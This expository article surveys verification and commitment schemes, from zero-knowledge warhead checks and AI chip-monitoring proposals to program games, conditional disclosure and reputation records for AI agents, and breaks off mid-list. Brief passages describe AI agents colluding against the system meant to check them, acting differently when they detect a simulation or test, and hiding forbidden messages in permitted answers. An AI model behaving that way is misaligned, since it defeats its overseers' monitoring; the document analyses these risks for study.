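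Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), proposed never recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs to open and checks that the buckets in each pair match. If Alice rigged one pair, he has a nine in ten chance of opening it. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If he finds 5,442 in both buckets, he knows that the bags were equal, but he can't work out how many marbles she added because he doesn't know how many were there before.

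With warheads, the marbles become bubbles that neutrons leave in a tube of gel. The version that Glaser and colleagues published in 2014 was tested by experiment two years later, when Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, carried out the following steps on a small scale:

1. The host loads each detector with the "negative" of a reference warhead. If the warhead would let through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles out of a possible 1,000, the host puts in 600 beforehand.
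2. The inspector decides at random which set of loaded detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test.
3. Both objects go in front of the neutron beam. If they are identical, every detector ends at about 1,000, as if nothing had been in the way.

The random choice stops the host from pairing a fake warhead with a matching fake negative. With one reference and one test object, a cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 95% after five rounds.

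Philippe and colleagues used aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. A matching set produced only random noise around the expected total of 1,191 bubbles. Swapping the pattern left to right, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced differences that chance could not plausibly explain. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a later design that places an "encrypting filter" in the beam with the weapon. The filter protects the weapon's design, assuming the signal depends only on the combined thickness of the weapon and filter.

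These methods prove that an object matches a reference, so someone must first establish that the reference is real, perhaps by letting inspectors choose a warhead from a deployed missile. Guards and seals must prevent a later swap. The inspectors must count only the bubbles in the detectors, because leftover radioactivity might reveal how the host had loaded them. The host's secrets are safe only if it follows the rules, since a fake produces a visible pattern that can expose them. These methods also cannot detect hidden warheads that the host has not declared.

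### Agreements about AI

Arms control is hardest for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian forms look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies and found almost no agreements in this "dead zone", which includes drones and cyber weapons. AI seems to belong there too, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general will probably fail. It is more hopeful about an agreement not to build superintelligence, which it argues could survive a less than ideal trade-off. An article in War on the Rocks is less hopeful, arguing that if winning an AI race might bring a lasting monopoly, states have less reason to hold back than they had under mutual nuclear vulnerability. In the model, this raises the payoff from arming, so a deal needs closer monitoring.

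Most proposals try to reduce the trade-off by monitoring the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues cite Coe and Vaynman on the danger of leaks and want the technical checks to protect models, data and code. They expect that a determined state could get round these checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

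*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a device at the entrance to a data centre that computes a hash of everything going in or out. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct typical data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later demand the data behind any hash, and a separate secure facility checks that data without showing it to them. Checking 3,200 hashes at random gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. The operator can watch the line to the inspectors through an optical splitter and confirm that it carries only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which avoids the problem with the red and green lights.

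The device stops the results of secret computing from leaving the building, but it doesn't stop the computing itself, and it can't find an undeclared data centre. It also depends on physical surveillance of the site and on a secure facility that the design leaves to others.

### What changes when the inspected thing is software

A company can copy an agent and let a counterpart test the copy away from the company's customer records and other business, whereas Iraq couldn't separate its weapons offices from Saddam's bodyguards. The test can also run inside secure hardware that reveals only the result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one such check, in which a sealed processor repeats part of a model's training and reports a pass or a fail.

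Copying an agent also makes a leak worse, because the counterpart can keep the working copy and experiment on it. Weapons inspectors, by contrast, don't get to keep the warhead they inspect. Suppose the seller in the car sale gets a copy of the buyer's agent to check that it doesn't make fake offers. If the agent accepts any price up to a fixed limit between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, the seller can find that limit to the dollar without reading any code, by making 13 trial offers that each halve the range.

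The agent that later bargains may also differ from the copy that was tested. Matching hashes can show that two programs are identical, but like the warhead test, this requires a genuine reference copy and proof of which program is running. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory, which can change after the test. Its operator can replace it in seconds, whereas a battleship takes years to build, and in the model, faster cheating calls for closer monitoring. The chip-counting schemes were designed for thousands of processors, so they might not reveal what one small agent was doing.

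The lesson of the naval treaties, to agree on something the other side can already see, carries over more easily. Two delivery firms could limit how many vans each sends into a street at once, which any driver can count, and keep their route-planning software private. Where that isn't possible, they could appoint a third party to inspect both agents. Coe and Vaynman also consider this remedy for states, but it works only if both sides trust the inspector and neither can infiltrate it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

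Commercial agents have one advantage over states because their principals can usually go to court if a counterpart misuses what it learned. The trade-off in the model exists only because A can't commit to not exploiting what inspections reveal. A program might be able to make that commitment in its own code, which is the idea behind conditional disclosure.

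## Can agents commit to reveal information only to those who will not exploit it?

Game theorists first studied how programs can commit to actions by showing each other their code, and later extended the idea to commitments about revealing private information.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Suppose the delivery firms Red and Blue both submit it. The code matches, so both share their route plans and get 3 each. If Red instead submits a program that withholds, Blue's program withholds too and Red gets 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium,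 even though the firms meet only once and nobody punishes them afterwards.

This approach is fragile because it requires the programs to match exactly. If Blue's programmer renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both firms get 1, even though Blue is as willing to share as before.

Caspar Oesterheld fixed this in 2019 with a program that, as DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its counterpart playing against it and copies the counterpart's choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the nested simulations cooperates outright. Each simulation above it copies that choice, so both real programs cooperate. With ε at 0.01, this takes about 100 levels on average. A firm whose program always withholds gets 4 when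 Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 the rest of the time. That averages 1.03, much less than the 3 it could get by sharing.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss another kind of program, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will both find such a proof and cooperate if the length limit is generous enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. The program never cooperates with one that defects against it, so it avoids the small loss in Oesterheld's version.

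All of these programs must read the counterpart's full code, and none of them handles a secret such as a price limit or a military weakness.

### An inspection that exposes a weak point

In the territorial dispute, side 2 wins a fight with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give side 2 a weak point in one of two places. Side 1 thinks both places equally likely, and it can launch a sneak attack on either one whether or not there is a war. Suppose a correct guess raises side 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers side 2's by 0.15, while a wrong guess lowers side 1's by 0.2. Guessing would then lower side 1's payoff by 0.05 on average, so it does not launch a sneak attack.

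Inspectors who measure side 2's strength will also find the weak point. A strong side 2 that lets them in is offered 0.6 and accepts, but the attack then leaves it with 0.45. It would have got 0.6 from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out, and the risk of war remains.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a deal that avoids the war. Side 2 admits the inspectors only if side 1 has committed not to exploit the weak point and to offer a share equal to side 2's chance of winning. The table lists side 1's payoff first.

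| | Side 2 is weak | Side 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure, low offer** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 (fight) |
| **Disclosure without conditions** | 0.9, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.45 |
| **Conditional disclosure** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

If side 2 is equally likely to be weak or strong, side 1 gets 0.5 on average both with no disclosure and with the conditional deal, so side 2 takes the whole gain from avoiding war. Other conditional deals would split the gain. For example, if side 1 offered 0.25 to a weak opponent and 0.65 to a strong one, each side would be 0.05 better off on average than with no disclosure.

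A better inspection could make the condition unnecessary. The warhead tests prove a match without showing the design. If an inspection could similarly prove side 2's strength without showing its weak point, a strong side 2 would have no reason to refuse it.

Such selective disclosure doesn't always work. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and they are tougher the higher they camp. In a fight, the enemy drops paratroopers as close to the warriors as it can, while the village wants the paratroopers to land high up, far from its houses. The village can prove as much or as little as it likes about the camp. In equilibrium, it discloses only if its warriors' strength is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. A weaker village stays silent so that the paratroopers will aim too high. It then ends up in a fight, even in some cases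 where a deal would have been better for both sides.

### A device that discloses on conditions

In a commitment game, players choose devices and the devices choose the actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each device also decide which players may learn its owner's type. It makes both decisions by looking at the other players' devices, which everyone submits at the same time. In the equilibrium they construct, each device follows two rules:

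- If every other player has submitted the agreed device, disclose the owner's type to all of them and carry out the agreed plan.
- If someone has submitted a different device, disclose only to the players with the agreed device, and join them in punishing the one without it.

The devices check what the other devices are, rather than what they decide. Otherwise, two devices that each disclose if the other does could wait for each other forever.

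DiGiovanni and Clifton then prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A set of payoffs can be an equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types, produces it. Second, each player, whatever its type, must get at least as much as it could secure if the others worked together to hold its payoff down without letting it learn their types. Every efficient outcome that gives all players this minimum can therefore be an equilibrium.

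To prove this, suppose one player submits a different device. The others notice, withhold their types from it and impose the punishment. The player then gets at most its minimum, and the agreed plan gave it at least that much, so it hasn't gained. Conversely, suppose a plan gives some player less than its minimum. That player could submit a device that ignores the agreement and takes the best available action, so the plan can't be an equilibrium.

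Part of the punishment is that the other players keep their types secret from the punished player, who might otherwise be able to avoid it. In an earlier model by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, devices disclose their owners' types unconditionally. This leaves the punishers open to exploitation, so fewer outcomes can be equilibria.

A player's guaranteed minimum can be lower than what it would get if nobody had a device. In the territorial dispute, a device could commit side 2 to fight, whatever it is offered, unless side 1 accepts the agreed deal. At even odds, that threat would limit side 1 to an average of 0.4, so a deal that gave it only 0.45 would also be an equilibrium, even though it averaged 0.5 without devices. Conditional disclosure can therefore avoid the waste of a war without ensuring that both sides gain.

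### Why the players don't need a reason to tell the truth

In 2013 the economist Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for devices that couldn't verify types. Her version also requires incentive compatibility, which means that no type can gain by pretending to be another. The conditional deal doesn't meet this requirement, because a weak side 2 gets 0.3 and would claim to be strong to get 0.7 if its type couldn't be verified.

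DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because their devices either prove the true type or disclose nothing. A weak side 2 therefore can't pretend to be strong, and if it hides its type, side 1's device treats that as a breach of the agreement.

This also gets around the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. Two agents in the car market could submit devices that prove their limits and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's. Every worthwhile sale would go through, compared with 9 in 16 under the best procedure without proof.

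However, such a proof is reliable only if the agent's own information is accurate. A buyer who would pay 9,000 dollars can tell his agent that his limit is 8,200. The agent will then unknowingly prove a false limit, and the car will sell for 8,100 instead of 8,500. Reading the agent's code won't expose this lie. An army's strength is harder to fake this way because inspectors can look at the army.

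### A program that does the device's job

The devices in the theorem recognise only exact copies of each other, like Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program that judges its counterparts by what they do, using Oesterheld's method. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

1. To choose an action, it runs its counterparts' programs to see whether they would disclose their types. If any would not, it punishes.
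2. If all would disclose, it runs their programs again to see how they would act. It follows the agreed plan if they all would, and otherwise punishes.
3. To decide whether to disclose, it checks both things. If every counterpart would disclose and follow the plan, it discloses to all of them. Otherwise it discloses only to those that disclose to it and also join in the punishment.
4. With probability ε it skips a check. It may disclose outright, or follow the plan without seeing how the others would act.

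The programs share the random draws in the last step. Each program runs several others, which run several more, so the calls multiply quickly and separate draws might never stop them all. A shared draw applies to every call at the same level of simulation. The level is hidden from the programs, because a program that could detect a simulation might cooperate there and then cheat in the real game.

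Skipping checks leaves some room for cheating. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no player can gain more than u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by submitting a different program, where u is the largest payoff anyone can get. If u is 1, this bound is about 0.020 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.108 when ε is 0.05. A strong side 2 gained only 0.1 from avoiding war, so with ε at 0.05 the theorem doesn't rule out gaining more from cheating than from the deal.

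A smaller ε makes the program slower, because the simulations are sure to stop only when two levels in a row have a draw below ε. That takes about 420 levels on average when ε is 0.05 and about 10,100 when it is 0.01. With two players, the number of calls roughly doubles at each level, so running every call separately would take far too long. Storing the results could avoid most of this work, since the calls at each level repeat.

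The bound also covers only what a cheat gains within the game. Even a counterpart that the program punishes may learn the program's secret, because the program sometimes discloses it outright. If this happens with probability 0.01 in each encounter, a counterpart that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of learning a secret that stays the same.

### What the theorem leaves exposed

The theorem protects secrets from players who break the agreement, but those who keep it learn each other's types in full. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider only devices that disclose everything or nothing, which is enough to prove their result, and don't look for the smallest disclosure that would work. In the territorial dispute, side 1 needs to know side 2's strength to make the right offer, but under full disclosure it also learns where the weak point is.

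The payoffs in the theorem depend only on the players' types and on what they do in that one game. Side 1's device keeps it from attacking the weak point during this dispute, but side 1 will still know where to strike if another dispute begins a year later. The players could add next year's actions to the game, but then the commitment would have to cover every later use of the information, including passing it to another country. A seller's agent could likewise keep its promise about the price of a car while its company saved the buyer's price limit for later use. Committing to forget the limit would be simpler, provided something could enforce it.

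The code an agent shares may itself contain secrets, and DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a counterpart could read them without disclosing its own. The agent also has to show that this code controls what it does.

One of the paper's two suggestions for protecting secrets is to build an agent in separate modules, so that it can show the code for its strategy while hiding the code for its private information. This would work for a car-buying agent that stores its spending limit in a separate file, but not for a neural network that mixes strategy and knowledge. The 2022 version of the paper warns that sharing such a network could expose exploitable information.

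Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report back only the commitment devices' decisions and the types those devices disclose. If a copy tries to send out something another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents. No mediator has to decide anything. But the box has to detect every forbidden message, including one that a copy hides in a permitted answer, perhaps by choosing between two equally good plans. DiGiovanni and Clifton think secure multiparty computation or privacy-preserving smart contracts, which are programs that execute agreements on a blockchain, might help to build such a box.

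Cryptography may also let an agent make promises about its code without showing it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) sets out a "commit-then-prove" scheme, in which someone irrevocably commits to a secret and can then prove statements about it. A seller's agent might use such a scheme to prove that its hidden rules never raise the price once it learns the buyer's limit. The buyer's agent would have to think of the right promises to ask for, since it couldn't read the rules to spot other ways the seller's agent could exploit the limit.

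DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and say that neither human institutions nor present AI systems have the abilities it requires. They also doubt that agents from different developers will understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

### Agents that see only part of each other

A language-model agent can't learn much by reading another agent's neural network, because the network is a huge list of numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, instead have a language model write each agent's strategy as ordinary code. The model can then read a counterpart's code and write a strategy that responds to it. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents forage together. However, writing strategies as readable code also makes any secrets in them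 easier to find.

Agents may not need to see each other's full code to cooperate. In experiments published in November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues had eight simple programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of its counterpart's code, each program received a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. The researchers measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that these probabilities removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, a program cooperated only if there was at least an 80% chance that it would have cooperated had it seen its counterpart's code.

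Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, with a view that blurred together programs that behave alike, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. In simulations where programs that earned more became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully at 48%. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 14%, or 7% when the blurring depended on how similar the programs' code was. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

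These thresholds depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem in logic, which affects how some pairs of programs play. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. The percentages come from eight toy programs, so a company can't use them to decide how much of its agent's code to publish.

A theorem in the same paper covers the case where each player can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the counterpart but takes whatever action the player wants. The two can then achieve only what they could have achieved without seeing each other's programs, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An agent could therefore disclose a great deal about its principal without giving the counterpart any reason to trust it, if none of what it discloses limits what it can do next. Similarly, a seller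 who tests a copy of the buyer's agent in practice negotiations learns little about the real one if the agent can tell practice from reality.

Duclaux and colleagues want to prevent cooperation in some settings. When developers use one AI system to check another, the two might collude, and in these experiments greater transparency made that easier. A company that makes its agents transparent to each other so that they can make safer deals may also help them collude against it.

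### Choosing a deal without sharing code

Agents that can read each other's code perfectly may still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal expects the other's program to yield to one that always insists on its own principal's preferred slot. Both principals then submit programs that insist, and no meeting takes place.

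The remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It first computes the outcome if both sides used their default strategies. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it, which here means slot 3. Under mild assumptions about what the players expect of each other, both players prefer to be willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. The programs must still be able to read each other's code, and the players are assumed to have no private information about how much they value each slot.

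Agents can also settle on a deal by making proposals. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to do this in three stages. Each agent proposes its next action, then sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, they must carry it out; otherwise, each acts as it likes. The agents don't show each other their code or say what they would do in other situations.

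In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and they always defected when there was no agreement. Agents that learned independently, with no way to commit, ended up defecting. The method also worked when agents had to take turns making sacrifices, provided they could commit to several steps at a time. In a game where each agent could contribute to a shared pool or benefit from the others' contributions without making its own, groups of up to ten agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

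Red and Blue could use the same method for their vans. Each agent would propose a route for the next hour, and neither would have to reveal its customer list or how it plans routes in general. But the method relies on something outside the agents to enforce the plan. In the experiments the environment did this automatically, whereas Red and Blue would need a contract or a shared traffic system. The agents in the experiments could also see the full state of the game, so the results don't show what would happen if one had a hidden weakness.

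Training raises another privacy problem. In one version, agents had access to each other's strategies while they learned. When they estimated the strategies instead, they still learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though less smoothly at first. The runs with up to ten agents also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off, which requires at least an estimate of every agent's payoffs. Companies that trained agents together in this way might reveal information during training that the agents later keep private.

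### When a counterpart can predict too much

Simulating an agent can help a counterpart decide whether to trust it, but the benefit depends on what the simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who can lend Bob's robot 100,000 dollars. If the robot is honest, she and Bob make 20,000 each. If it steals the money, she loses all of it to Bob. Alice can't tell which will happen, so she doesn't lend the money.

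Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to predict exactly what the robot will do. In equilibrium, she sometimes pays for the prediction and sometimes trusts the robot without it, and the robot sometimes steals. Both she and Bob still do better on average than if she had walked away.

Now suppose the simulation reveals only the probability that the robot will be honest. If that probability were 100%, Bob could lower it to 99% and Alice would still lend. He could keep lowering it to about 83%, where she gains nothing on average from lending. She then can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she stops paying for it, and the outcome is the same as without simulation.

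The result improves if Alice can also trust the robot partially, which limits both her losses and Bob's profit. Bob then has a reason not to go below about 88%, because Alice would switch to partial trust. If simulation is cheap enough, both make a profit.

Predicting an agent's exact move works better than learning only its probabilities in the basic lending game, but it can do harm when the agent needs to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, learning that a robot picks each move a third of the time gives Alice no advantage, while predicting its next move lets her win every round. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games, the simulated agent's need for privacy makes exact prediction worse for the players overall than learning only the probabilities.

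Suppose Alice and Bob can each earn 20 from a business that needs Bob's robot to carry cash along one of three routes, which the robot picks at random. If Alice arranges a robbery on the right route, she gains 10 and Bob loses 50, but a wrong guess costs her 10. With only a one in three chance of being right, she doesn't try. If she can easily predict the robot's choice, she will, so Bob never starts the business and they each miss out on the 20. Alice would be better off without the ability to predict the route, as long as she could prove to Bob that she didn't have it.

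## How much of an agent's past must its partners be able to see?

If Alice and Bob did business every week, Alice could check after each deal whether the cash had arrived, and end the arrangement if it hadn't. She wouldn't need to predict what Bob's robot would do. Repeated dealing can therefore support cooperation without either side reading the other's code. But each side has to find out what the other did, and when agents keep changing partners, an agent's future partners may have to find out what it did too.

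### Two firms that meet every day

Suppose the delivery firms Red and Blue choose every day whether to share their route plans, with the same payoffs as before. Both share until one withholds, and from then on both withhold. Each firm values tomorrow's payoff at a fraction δ of today's.

If Red withholds, it gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 on every later day (1 instead of 3). The later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is therefore at least as good for Red as withholding when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

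This assumes that Blue always notices. But Red might send a plan that leaves out its best streets, and Blue might blame the delays on ordinary traffic. If Blue notices only with probability p, Red's expected loss falls to 2pδ/(1 − δ), and δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2p). If δ is the chance that the firms will meet again, we can calculate from this minimum how many meetings they must expect.

| Chance that Blue notices | Lowest δ that supports sharing | Average number of meetings |
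|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 51 |

False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain. If Blue catches half of Red's cheating but also wrongly accuses an honest Red one day in ten, δ must be at least 0.59, and the arrangement lasts only ten days on average even if Red never cheats. Better monitoring would help, but to check yesterday's plan, Blue has to learn where Red's vans went, which reveals roughly where Red's customers are.

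### When partners keep changing

If Red deals with a different firm every day, Blue can't punish it for cheating, so other firms must. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. A member whose partner cheats starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and eventually the cheating reaches whoever started it.

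That is a weak threat in a large market. Even if the number of cheats doubled every round, cheating would take about 20 rounds to reach a million agents. A single mistake would start the same collapse. Large communities therefore need some kind of record that travels with each member.

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) proved that agents can sustain cooperation by seeing only what a partner did in the past, without knowing how the partner's own partners behaved. For the vans, with δ at 0.9, seeing yesterday's action is enough. Each firm shares with any partner that shared yesterday, and shares 63% of the time with one that withheld. Withholding then gains a firm 1 today but makes tomorrow's partner 37 percentage points less likely to share. A partner's sharing is worth 3, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.37 × 3, or about 1, which cancels the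 gain.

The gain and the loss cancel out, so no firm has a reason to cheat, to follow the rule, or to look at anyone's record. In *Community enforcement with observation costs*, Awaya (2014) points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking at records costs even a tiny amount, though letting the players send each other messages can restore it. People also may not respond to records as the theory predicts. In *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) ran an experiment with paid participants and found that information about partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself, apparently because some people always defect.

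*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) sets a higher standard, under which every member must strictly prefer to follow the rule. A record of each firm's own actions then isn't enough in the van example. A firm gains 1 and gets the same bad mark whether it withholds from a known cheat or from an honest partner. So a bad mark harmful enough to make firms share with honest partners also makes them share with cheats, and nobody punishes the cheats.

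Suppose instead that sharing with a firm that withholds yields −1 rather than 0. Withholding then yields 1 more than sharing if the partner shares, and 2 more if the partner withholds. If a bad mark reduced a firm's payoff from future business by 1.5, the firm would share with the first partner and withhold from the second, as cooperation requires.

Let the payoff be 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. Clark and colleagues found that if members live long and errors are rare, a record of each member's own actions can support full cooperation when l is greater than g and g is below 1, or when l is greater than g + g². If neither condition holds, it supports none, provided that partners never settle for an outcome when another stable one would suit both better. For the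 original vans, g and l are both 0.5, so neither condition holds.

Cooperation becomes possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma if an agent's record also includes what its past partners did in return. One rule that works is to give each agent good or bad standing. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, while agents in bad standing always defect. An agent loses its good standing after any deal in which only one side cooperated, even if it was the side that cooperated, and regains it after a fixed number of deals in which both sides defected. A partner needs to see only whether the agent is currently in good standing, but whoever keeps the standings has to learn what both sides did in every deal.

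An agent's record can contain less if agents can refuse to deal. A firm that can keep its vans at home, rather than having to either share or withhold them, can avoid a cheat without appearing to cheat. Clark and colleagues show that a record of each agent's own actions is then enough to sustain cooperation. Most trading agents can refuse a deal, so the more intrusive record may often be unnecessary.

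Agents must not be able to edit their own records, however. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studied players who can erase individual marks, much as some restaurants bribe customers to remove bad reviews. A player who can always keep its present record can cheat without damaging it, so once a better record would no longer help, the player has no reason to cooperate. Pei proved that players who stay in the market long enough almost never cooperate. Letting agents delete unflattering entries as a basic privacy protection could therefore undo the benefit of keeping records.

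### Money in place of a record

Payment can support some of the same cooperation without a history of named persons. *Money is Memory* (1996), by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota, compares money with memory in economies where nobody can commit to future actions. Kocherlakota defined memory as knowledge of the full history of everyone a person has dealt with, directly or indirectly, and money as a fixed stock of objects with no use of their own. He proved that memory can achieve anything money can, and concluded that money is a primitive form of memory.

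Suppose Red lends a van to Blue on Monday, Blue lends one to a third firm, Green, on Tuesday, and Green lends one to Red on Wednesday. No firm repays the one that helped it. With a public record, Green can lend to Red because it can see that Red lent to Blue on Monday. With tokens, Blue gives Red a token on Monday, and Red gives it to Green on Wednesday. The token is evidence that Red helped somebody, but Green doesn't learn whom or when.

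Money can't always replace memory, because a firm that has spent its last token after a bad week looks the same as one that has never helped anyone. But *Money versus memory* describes how money can work better than a record that leaves out trading opportunities. Such a record might show that Blue didn't lend a van, but not whether Blue had one to spare. Even with money, agents still need to check the current deal. If Blue pays for Red's route plan, Blue still has to find out whether the plan was accurate.

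The privacy benefit also disappears if the payments are public. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) rated the providers that AI agents bought from, using 66 million payments averaging about nine cents on 16 blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. A provider's rating depends on how its payment history connects it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers' ratings, manipulation cost a fifth of those buyers' total spending, so the ratings are fairly hard to fake. They work because anyone can see which accounts pay which providers.

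### Whose record is it?

An AI agent, unlike a human trader, may have more than one past. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would link to facts such as test results and earlier incidents, and different parties could see different facts. For example, a regulator might see the user's name while a counterpart does not.

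A new session has no past, though, so a record of that session alone would give a counterpart very little information. The ID could instead list incidents involving the whole AI system or the same user. A system-wide list would mix together many principals who gave their agents different instructions. A list for one user would track that person across deals, and it is the one that could deter cheating, because the principal is who loses business. The software may also change, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) warns that existing reputation methods don't deal with an agent whose code changes under the same name.

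An agent can be linked to its principal without the principal's name being made public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, such as for a legal claim. It also warns that attackers could steal stored identities, or use a leaked log of an agent's activity to work out which agents are worth attacking and which websites to plant traps on.

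ERC-8004, a public reputation system for agents, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can post feedback that they can later revoke but never delete. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. The study flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Without those reviewers' feedback, 16% to 87% of the rated agents had no valid feedback left. Honest clients of such a system therefore leave a permanent record of their dealings but get little reliable information in return.

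### Starting again under a new name

The risk of a bad record does not deter an agent that can discard it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a large population in which players can change their names at any time for free. A player who cheats can return under a new name, so established players have to treat all newcomers badly enough to discourage this. In their scheme, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return.

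If a fraction α of players leave and are replaced each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 5% when a tenth leave each round and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. In a market where agents come and go quickly, distrust of newcomers could reduce payoffs substantially.

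A good reputation may tempt an agent to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a trusted agent attracts more business and therefore has more to steal. An agent that handles 10,000 dollars of orders for a 2% fee earns 200 dollars by being honest, but might be able to take most of the 10,000. Agents could put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat, but this would tie up honest agents' money too. An entry fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may also keep out an honest newcomer with little money.

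Friedman and Resnick's own solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonym. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
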